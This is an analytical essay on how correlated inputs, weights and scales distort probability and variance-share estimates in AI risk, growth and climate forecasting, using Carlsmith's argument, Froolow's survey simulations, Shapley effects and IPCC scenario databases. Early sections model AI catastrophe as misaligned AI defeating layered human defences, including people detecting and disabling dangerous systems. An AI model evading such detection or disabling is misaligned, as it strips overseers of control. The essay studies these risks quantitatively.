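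Correlation cannot explain the whole gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates. Even if Carlsmith's six numbers were the unconditional probabilities of the steps, the strongest possible correlation would give a total of no more than 40 percent, because all six steps together cannot be more likely than the least likely one. Soares's total is higher than that because he also thinks individual steps are more likely. He gave 90 percent to the alignment step and 95 percent to the step from large-scale damage to loss of power, while Carlsmith gave each 40 percent.

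Soares also sketched a reverse argument, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is easy and the research community is competent. Illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three, so the result depends mainly on whether they are necessary. Either side can lower the estimated probability of an outcome by breaking it into steps, so both have to show that their steps are required.

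### Layers of protection that fail together

Correlation can also raise the risk in a model based on humanity's defences against AI catastrophe. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI turns out to have safe goals, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent.

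Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that 50 percent is too low for the last defence. Detecting dangerous AI will probably require help from other AI, and that help is reliable only if AI has safe goals. Suppose half of the chance of successful detection depends on such help. When alignment fails, that half disappears, and the chance that detection fails rises from 50 to 75 percent:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

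This is an increase of a half, not of roughly a third as Grossi says. If a further part of detection depends on a successful ban, the risk rises to 10.4 percent. These figures assume that possibilities about which nothing is known are equally likely, a principle that Grossi acknowledges is controversial. Even without that principle, a fourth layer of defence adds less protection than it seems to if defences can fail for the same reason.

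Attempts to build one defence may weaken another. Grossi imagines a warning event that leads governments to cut AI research. If a powerful system then appeared anyway, the methods for controlling it would be out of date. A calculation that gives each layer of defence a fixed probability cannot include this effect, because the chance of detection depends on whether anyone tried a ban.

### How uncertain inputs skew the risk

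Before building the time-dependent model described earlier, Froolow used the same 2022 survey to study uncertainty about the probabilities in Carlsmith's argument. Forty-two people had estimated the probability of each step in a version of the argument. For each simulation, Froolow picked one person's answer at random for the first step, another person's for the second, and so on, then multiplied them. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

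In 5,000 simulations, about half the results were below 3 percent, and around 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. Froolow's summary figure was 1.6 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from a calculation that ignored the uncertainty.

The results bunch near zero because a high probability at one step cannot make up for a low one at another. Even a step at 100 percent only leaves the product of the other steps unchanged. Six steps at 60 percent give 4.7 percent. If one of the six falls to 10 percent and another rises to 100, the result is 1.3 percent.

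Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that finding out whether we do would be worth a lot of money. But much of the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent comes from averaging the log odds of the simulations, which gives great weight to very small probabilities. The ordinary average is 9.6 percent.

The ordinary average is the right one for a decision that depends on the overall chance of catastrophe. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 1 percent or 49 percent, the overall risk is 25 percent. When the inputs are drawn independently, the ordinary average of their product equals the product of their ordinary averages, so uncertainty about the inputs makes most of the results low without lowering their average.

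Mixing different people's answers lowers the average if each person's answers are correlated across steps. Suppose one respondent says 90 percent for all six steps and another says 10 percent. Multiplying each person's own answers gives totals that average 26.6 percent, as in the two-world example, but mixing their answers gives an average of 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent. When a reader raised this problem, Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead. The ordinary average rose from 9.6 to 17.3 percent, and the average taken in log odds rose from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. Missing answers may explain part of the change.

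Froolow considered an error of this size tolerable when the estimates range over several orders of magnitude. Most of the correlation involved a single step, whether alignment is easy, and merging the six steps into four hardly changed the log-odds average. This is a fair defence of the claim that the distribution is skewed, but a weaker defence of the low headline figure, because most of the drop in the ordinary average disappears when each person's answers stay together.

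Whether to keep each respondent's answers together depends on why they are correlated, which the survey answers alone do not show. Some respondents may simply be gloomy and give high numbers to everything. The correlation is then a personal bias, and mixing answers across respondents helps to remove it. Others may have a consistent picture of the future, such as very fast progress that makes every later step more likely, and mixing would discard something they know.

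### The effect on the shares

Correlation also upsets the division of variance among inputs. Consider again the sum of two inputs with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.5, and assume that both follow bell curves. If one input is 1 above its mean, the other is on average 0.5 above its own, so the expected sum is 1.5 higher. The first-order Sobol index of each input is therefore:

first-order index = 1.5² / 3 = 0.75

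Once the other input is known, the variance that remains in this one is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75:

total index = 0.75 / 3 = 0.25

The two first-order indices add up to 1.5 and the two total indices to 0.5, so neither set divides the variance into shares.

| Correlation | Variance of the sum | First-order index of each input | Total index of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
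| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With a correlation of 0.9, each input has a first-order index of 95 percent and a total index of 5 percent. The first-order index is the share of the variance that learning one input would remove, and it is high here because learning either input also reveals most of the other. The total index is the share that learning an input would remove if the other were already known.

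A gap between the two indices also stops being a sign of interaction, since the plain sum here has a gap but no interactions. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains that modellers can still calculate Sobol indices for correlated inputs, but the indices no longer clearly identify where the variability comes from.

### Shapley effects

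One solution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide what a team produces among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. In 2014 Art Owen used this method to divide the variance of a model's output among independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum extended it to correlated inputs in 2016 and called the resulting shares Shapley effects.

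The calculation imagines someone learning the inputs one after another. Each input gets credit for the share of variance that disappears when its turn comes, and its Shapley effect is the average credit over all possible orders:

Shapley effect of X = average over all orders of (share explained after learning X − share explained just before)

Two inputs can be ordered in only two ways. An input's contribution is its first-order index when it comes first and its total index when it comes last. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the Shapley effect of each input is the average of these, (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5, and the shares sum to one.

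The inputs need not be equally important. Suppose the logarithm of a growth forecast is the sum of two inputs, how much AI can do, with a variance of 4, and how quickly firms adopt it, with a variance of 1. If they are independent, they account for 80 and 20 percent of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, the shares are as follows:

| | Credit if learned first | Credit if learned second | Shapley effect |
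|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI can do | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| How quickly firms adopt it | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

Adoption's share rises from 20 to 34 percent, although its variance has not changed, because knowing how quickly firms adopt AI now also gives some information about what AI can do.

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) argues for this method. Shapley proved that it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, inputs that contribute equally get equal shares, an input that never adds any information gets nothing, and the shares for two games added together are the sums of the separate shares. Shapley effects also cannot be negative. An older extension of the analysis of variance to correlated inputs can give negative shares, and its conditions fail even for correlated normal distributions.

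However, an input can get a share even if it does not appear in the formula. If a forecast equals X₁, and X₂ has a correlation of ρ with X₁, the share of X₂ is ρ²/2. That is 12.5 percent for a correlation of 0.5 and about 40 percent for 0.9. Owen and Prieur find it reasonable that two inputs should share equally when each completely determines the other, since either one is enough to predict the result. But the share of X₂ is misleading for someone who wants to know what causes the result, because changing X₂ would not affect the forecast unless it also changed X₁.

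The calculation can also be slow, because it needs the variance explained by every group of inputs. Tadepalli's six inputs form 63 groups, and the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model form about 8.6 billion. Song, Nelson and Staum shorten the calculation by sampling orders of the inputs at random. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, also replace a slow model with a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs.

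### How modellers build correlation in

A modeller who has a distribution for each input still needs a rule for sampling the inputs jointly. One such rule is a copula, which sets how strongly the inputs move together without changing their individual distributions.

In the most common version, the modeller draws two numbers from correlated bell curves, converts each to a percentile, and finds the value at that percentile in the corresponding input's distribution. Aghion and Bunel considered exposed shares from 18.5 to 68 percent and labour savings from 27 to 40 percent. If all values in each range are equally likely, draws of 1.0 and 0.6 correspond to the 84th and 73rd percentiles, or an exposed share of 60 percent and a saving of 36 percent.

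The choice of copula is another assumption. Two copulas can give the same overall correlation but differ in how often both inputs are extreme at once. This difference matters most for forecasts of explosive growth or catastrophe.

Modellers can instead represent the shared cause directly, as Carlsmith proposed. In the sum of two inputs with a correlation of 0.5, each input could consist of a shared part with a variance of 0.5 and a separate part with a variance of 0.5. The shared part is counted twice in the sum, so it contributes 2² × 0.5 = 2 to the total variance of 3, while each separate part contributes 0.5. Because the three parts are independent, ordinary Sobol indices work again, and they give 67 percent to the shared cause and 17 percent to each separate part. The Shapley effects, which are 50 percent for each input, don't show that the shared cause accounts for two thirds of the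 uncertainty.

Surveys can measure the link by asking conditional questions, as Rosenberg and colleagues did in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. The concerned group's medians were a 20 percent risk of catastrophe overall, a 43 percent chance of world growth above 15 percent in some year before 2070, and a 26 percent risk if such growth occurs. If one person held all three views, consistency would require a risk without such growth of:

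(0.20 − 0.43 × 0.26) / 0.57 = 15%

The correlation between the two events would then be about 0.13. This figure is rough because a group's median answers don't have to be consistent with each other the way one person's beliefs do. The same arithmetic also works on individual answers, and it avoids asking people for a correlation, which few can estimate directly.

### Coding and research judgement in the AI Futures Model

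In the AI Futures Model, the arrival date of a superhuman coder is linked to how aggressively AI improves itself after automating AI research. This self-improvement is at least as aggressive as in the *AI 2027* model's median case in 17 percent of all simulations, but in 35 percent of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027.

An aggressive simulation is about 2.6 times as likely as any other to produce a superhuman coder in 2027. Multiplying the probability of an early coder by 17 percent would give only half the model's probability of an early coder followed by very rapid self-improvement.

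The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the link. Some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, so a high draw speeds up both stages. The team also correlated the inputs that set how quickly AI improves at coding with those for research taste. Rerunning the model without the imposed correlations would show how much each reason contributes to the rise from 17 to 35 percent.

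Daniel Kokotajlo is unsure whether earlier arrival of the superhuman coder goes with faster or slower self-improvement. If it arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more computing power by then, which might make self-improvement extremely fast. The disagreement matters most to people preparing for the fastest scenarios, because the sign of the correlation affects how likely those scenarios are, even if everyone agrees on the distribution of each input.

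Inputs can also be correlated in forecasts for individual firms. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether language models would save money for teams that respond to cyberattacks. It treats the uncertain inputs as random variables centred on published benchmarks and uses Monte Carlo simulation to find the probability of a profit and the possible loss. Accuracy is a shared cause that links several parts of the calculation, since a less accurate model saves less work and creates more errors to fix.

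Drawing inputs independently would miss any links between them that the equations do not contain. For example, a wave of attacks might increase both the number of alerts and the time each one takes. The average cost would then be higher than independent draws suggest, and very expensive years would be more common. An estimate of the worst likely loss is especially sensitive to such links because that loss depends on several things going wrong together.

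### Data that could measure the correlations

The most useful data on coding and research taste would be repeated measurements of both in the same AI systems. Kokotajlo would like a good study of coding uplift every six months. If researchers also tested the same systems on choosing and interpreting experiments, they could see whether unusually fast gains in one skill accompany unusually fast gains in the other. It would not be enough for both to improve over time, since almost all AI abilities do.

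Existing benchmarks offer a partial substitute. To estimate how quickly research taste will improve, the AI Futures Project looked at how quickly AI had passed through the range of human performance on other measures. Researchers could use the same records to check whether AI that quickly reached the level of an average professional in a skill also moved quickly from there to the level of the best. Measurements of long coding tasks may become scarce, though, because longer tasks cost more to build and to test on people. Kokotajlo feared that METR would have almost stopped measuring time horizons by 2027.

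Modellers could use records of past forecasts to check whether errors on other inputs are correlated, for example whether forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores in a given year also tend to underestimate revenue and adoption. If surveys published each respondent's full set of answers, with names removed, modellers could keep those answers together instead of mixing different respondents' answers as Froolow did.

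Estimating the correlations precisely would take many observations. With 20 pairs of measurements and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. For the sum of two inputs with a variance of 1 each, the total variance could then be between 2.1 and 3.5, and the first-order index of each input between 0.54 and 0.89.

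## Whether the shares have one correct value

A variance share depends partly on the analyst, who decides how likely each scenario is, what scale to measure the forecasts on and which models to include. Data alone therefore cannot settle the share, although more measurements would narrow an estimate of how strongly two inputs are correlated. A sceptic can argue that a division of the variance reflects the analyst's choices as much as the forecasts.

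### Changing the weights and the scale

In the invented example, models A and B forecast 0.2 and 0.6 points of extra growth under slow progress, and 0.8 and 4.4 points under rapid progress. With equal weights, the scenario accounts for 42 percent of the variance. Other weights give very different shares for the same four forecasts.

| Weights | Total variance | Scenario | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
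| All equal | 2.85 | 42% | 35% | 22% |
| Slow progress 90% | 0.80 | 55% | 16% | 29% |
| Rapid progress 90% | 3.36 | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| Model A 90% | 0.80 | 26% | 45% | 29% |
| Model B 90% | 3.62 | 84% | 10% | 6% |

Someone who thinks slow progress is 90 percent likely would attribute 55 percent of the variance to the scenario, the highest share that any scenario weights can give when the two models count equally. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 90 percent likely would attribute only 13 percent to the scenario, because the models nearly agree under slow progress but are far apart under rapid progress.

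A share can also rise while the uncertainty it represents shrinks. Putting 90 percent of the weight on slow progress cuts the variance between scenarios from 1.21 to 0.44, but the total variance falls by a larger proportion, so the scenario's share rises.

The scale matters too. The next table keeps the weights equal and changes only what the analyst measures.

| What the analyst measures | Scenario | Model | Interaction |
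|---|---|---|---|
| Points of growth added by AI | 42% | 35% | 22% |
| Logarithm of those points | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| Logarithm of total growth, with a 2 percent baseline | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Whether AI adds more than 1 point | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Logarithms compare forecasts by their ratio. Model B's forecast is 3 times model A's under slow progress and 5.5 times under rapid progress, so the ratio less than doubles, while the difference between the models grows ninefold, from 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. The interaction therefore nearly disappears in the second row, but most of it returns when the analyst adds ordinary growth before taking logarithms. In the last row, only model B's forecast under rapid progress passes the threshold.

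The right scale depends on the question. A finance ministry estimating tax revenue needs percentage points, while someone asking why forecasts differ by a factor of ten needs ratios.

Defenders of variance shares can reply that the shares are still not arbitrary. Once someone states their probabilities and chooses a scale, the arithmetic gives one answer. Two people with different beliefs should get different shares, just as they would get different average forecasts. On this view, the correct way to divide the variance depends on a person's beliefs, so there is no single correct division for AI forecasts in general.

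### Scenarios without probabilities

That reply works only if someone has assigned probabilities to the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues publish no probabilities for their three scenarios, in which growth in 2030 is 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent. Equal weights would give a variance of 31, and weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent would give 15. An analyst who used either set would be adding an opinion that is not in the paper.

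Emissions scenarios have the same problem. Lehner and colleagues describe them as what-if scenarios without probabilities, and add that this does not make them equally likely. Hawkins and Sutton's original chart drew criticism because it showed uncertainty around the average of all the scenarios, which looked like a best estimate. Lehner and colleagues redrew the chart to avoid that impression, but they still calculated the scenario term as the variance across the scenario averages, which gives every scenario the same weight.

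The survey by Karger and colleagues avoids part of this problem because respondents supplied their own scenario probabilities. The team still had to choose a scale and a cap on growth.

### The models that happen to exist

The available models are what climate scientists call an "ensemble of opportunity", a collection of whatever models research groups happened to build. Pollsters can draw a random sample from a list of voters, but nobody has a list of all the reasonable models of an economy with advanced AI, so nobody can say whether the existing models are representative of them.

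As a result, a copied model counts as additional evidence. If another team published a duplicate of model A and the analyst weighted all three models equally, the share from scenarios would fall from 42 to 32 percent and the share from models would rise from 35 to 41 percent. Partial copies are common. Many climate models share components and code, and many growth estimates share Acemoglu's formula.

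An analyst who recognises the duplicate can correct for it, but an error common to all the models is harder to notice. Suppose A and B omit the same feedback, so every forecast is half what it should be. The correct forecasts would be 0.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 8.8 points. The total variance would be four times as large, but every share would be unchanged. The official growth estimates based on Acemoglu's framework may share an error of this kind.

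### Testing the division on climate models

Climate researchers have enough simulations to check how well a method divides uncertainty into shares. Hawkins and Sutton's method fits a smooth curve to each run. A slow natural fluctuation can bend the curve, and the method then counts the bend as a difference between models.

Lehner and colleagues tested this with seven models. Research centres had run each model between 16 and 100 times, changing only the starting conditions. Lehner and colleagues took the runs of one model, treated them as if they came from different models, and applied the curve-fitting method. Because the runs all came from one model, any disagreement between models that the method found was an error.

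The method worked fairly well for the whole planet. For global temperature, the false disagreement peaked at about 10 percent of the total uncertainty around 2020, and at no more than 20 percent with any model, then fell below 5 percent by 2040. For global rainfall, it peaked at about 25 percent in the 2020s.

The method did much worse for smaller regions. For temperature in the British Isles, the false share peaked at 10 to 50 percent, depending on the model. For summer rainfall in the Sahel, the error remained large throughout the century. Using many models partly compensates, because errors in the individual curves affect the overall spread less.

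AI surveys could have a similar flaw. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned group's median more than halved when the researchers repeated one question and allowed more time. A survey that asks each person once would count such instability as disagreement between people. Asking everyone twice would show how much of the measured disagreement is noise.

Lehner and colleagues also applied Hawkins and Sutton's method to two generations of climate models, one with 28 models and a newer one with 21. The table shows the shares of uncertainty in local temperature change, averaged across the globe. Natural variability accounts for the rest.

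| Decade | Source | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045–2054 | Model | 26% | 65% |
| 2045–2054 | Scenario | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | Model | 24% | 45% |
| 2085–2094 | Scenario | 74% | 54% |

For the middle of the century, scenarios contribute more uncertainty than models in the older set, and models contribute more in the newer one. The newer set includes models that warm more strongly, so its models differ more from each other. Its scenarios also separate later, because the historical part of the simulations runs to 2014 instead of 2005. Anyone who used the older figures to decide whether to study emissions or climate models would have reached the opposite conclusion with the newer figures a few years later.

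Part of the contrast between the two generations of climate models disappears when the scale or the weights change. When Lehner and colleagues measured global rainfall against the amount of warming instead of the calendar year, the two generations had almost the same uncertainty. Giving more weight to models that reproduced the warming from 1981 to 2014 also brought the generations' temperature projections closer together. AI researchers could try the first approach by comparing growth forecasts at the same share of automated tasks instead of in the same year. The second would require a longer record of forecasts that have already been checked against outcomes.

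### The spread of energy scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, keeps a database of scenarios for cutting emissions. In 2023, energy researchers used Sobol's method to divide the spread of about 1,150 of them among the climate target, the model and all other assumptions.

Two models had produced 49 percent of the scenarios in the database. To stop them from dominating, the researchers drew 3,000 scenarios, with repeats, from each pairing of a model and a target, so that almost every pairing counted equally. The drawback is that a scenario counts for more when its pairing contains few others. The only scenario in one pairing counted as much as all 84 in another.

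The interaction between model and target averaged 16 percent of the variance in 2050, which was too much to ignore. The researchers divided it between the two sources so that the three shares would add up to one.

The climate target explained most of the spread in greenhouse gas emissions and in the use of most fossil fuels. Among the sectors, its share of the spread in emissions was lowest for buildings, at 48 percent. But the models explained most of the spread in individual technologies such as solar and nuclear power, and about 60 percent of the spread in electricity use in transport, industry and buildings. When the researchers instead measured electricity as a fraction of each sector's energy use, the models' share fell to as little as 40 percent.

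Earlier comparisons, which used fewer scenarios, gave conflicting results on whether emissions projections depend more on the model or on the target. Based on the larger analysis, policymakers can treat the decline of coal as a common feature of ambitious climate policy, but they should be wary of a specific figure for solar power in 2050, especially if it comes from a single model.

Other assumptions rarely explained much of the spread. The researchers thought this was partly because most of the scenarios start from the same "middle of the road" story about population and the economy. They called for scenarios with more varied economic growth, lifestyles and technology preferences. A small share can therefore mean that modellers have not explored a source of uncertainty, just as AI progress looks less important when an official exercise leaves out full automation.

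The uneven database also affects the IPCC's headline numbers. For example, the date at which emissions reach net zero depends considerably on the model and the study that contributed the most scenarios. Giving each model or each study equal weight is not a simple fix. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes explicit weights for a scenario's relevance, quality and diversity, and these also change the net-zero dates. Choosing the weights is still a judgement, but readers can see the choice and try another.

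### Choosing policies without weights

Some researchers avoid the problem by not assigning probabilities. They speak of *deep uncertainty* when the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model and its inputs. They look for a policy that does acceptably well in many models instead of dividing the variance.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link the economy and the climate, describes two rules for choosing a policy. The max-min rule is to choose the policy with the best worst case. The min-max regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best choice for the future that occurs.

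Suppose a government must decide how much to prepare for job losses from AI, and the four cells of the invented example are the possible futures. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars, including preparation and harm from job losses.

| Preparation | Slow, model A | Slow, model B | Rapid, model A | Rapid, model B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 60 | 40 |
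| Moderate | 6 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Large | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Large preparation is the best option under the max-min rule because it costs 20 in its worst case, while the other options cost 25 and 60 in theirs. According to the review, this rule is often too conservative. In this example, large preparation costs 20 in three futures where moderate preparation costs 6 or 7. Moderate preparation is the best option under the regret rule.

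A government that minimised the average cost would also choose moderate preparation if all four futures were equally likely. If slow progress had a 90 percent chance, the government would choose no preparation. The regret rule gives the same answer in both cases because it uses no probabilities.

However, these rules still depend on which futures the analyst includes. If the analyst adds a fifth future in which no preparation costs 200, moderate preparation 90 and large preparation 30, the largest regret from moderate preparation rises to 60, and the regret rule switches to large preparation. One extreme model can therefore determine which option the rule selects, even if almost nobody believes that model.

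The choice of models also matters in real applications. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies robust decision-making to many climate-economy models with different structures and finds that this approach favours faster emissions cuts. Earlier work often varied only a few inputs of a single model, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. According to *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025), climate modellers often analyse uncertainty but rarely use the results directly to design robust policies.

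Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach to AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They favour measures that would be useful whether very capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. They would let evidence of dangerous abilities guide security policy and observed job losses guide much of labour policy, though governments would have to build the programmes for displaced workers beforehand.

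They also acknowledge that concern about a possible catastrophe can justify almost any precaution, while the losses precaution causes, such as research that never happens, are hard to see. Many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

### What AI forecasting lacks

The RAND review found that AI forecasting lacks much of what climate researchers use to check their models. Sarma and colleagues describe few independent models, most built by one person or a small team. Their examples include Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, which bases its dates on estimates of the human brain's computing power. They report that nobody has systematically replicated either model or tried to break it.

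The review found no resolved forecasts of artificial general intelligence, so nobody can check who is good at predicting it. Forecasters therefore have no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers relative to superforecasters. The field also has no validated model of how technical ability turns into economic change. The review rates economic impact forecasts and specific arrival dates as weak signals, and trends in computing power and investment as strong ones.

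The review is a broad synthesis, not a systematic search of the literature. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers checked and revised. The review is also inconsistent about whether forecasts are independent. It treats the shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because several independent methods agree, but warns elsewhere that forecasters share social networks and incentives that can produce correlated errors. If the methods' errors are correlated, their agreement is weaker evidence than the review suggests.

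Outsiders have checked some models. For example, titotal reviewed the *AI 2027* model, and METR built a simpler alternative to that model's successor. Sarma and colleagues want to make such work routine. They call for independent replication, competing models with different structures, and a catalogue of the assumptions in each leading model.

A catalogue would help to explain why forecasts differ, but dividing the variance would also require running every model on the same scenarios.

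### Shares as a guide to research

Defenders of variance shares can accept most of these criticisms and still find the shares useful for choosing what to research. Lehner and colleagues give this as a reason for dividing uncertainty, since a large model share shows where better models would help most. Rules such as min-max regret help a government choose a policy, but they do not show a research funder which uncertainty to reduce.

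Each share is the most uncertainty that research into that source could remove, and research seldom settles a question completely. In the invented example with equal weights, if one project could remove half of the model's 35 percent and another a tenth of the scenario's 42 percent, the first would narrow the forecast about four times as much. The funder would also need to compare the projects' costs.

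The interaction is a reason to study both sources, because learning the scenario and the model together removes all of the variance, including the 22 percent that neither would remove alone. *New potential to reduce uncertainty in regional climate projections* (Lehner, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case for combining evidence about future society with evidence about the climate's response. The two together reduce the uncertainty of regional projections more than either does alone.

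For this purpose, a share needs to come with its weights, its scale and the set of models behind it, so that the analyst can vary each one and see whether the ranking changes. In the invented example it does, because the scenario's share ranges from 13 to 84 percent.

Some real results are less sensitive to the scenario weights. In the Karger survey, the scenario's share of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 stays small even if rapid progress is given a much higher probability. Under either weighting, learning how fast AI will progress would do little to narrow those economists' forecasts. The share would be far larger for people who expect rapid progress to transform growth.
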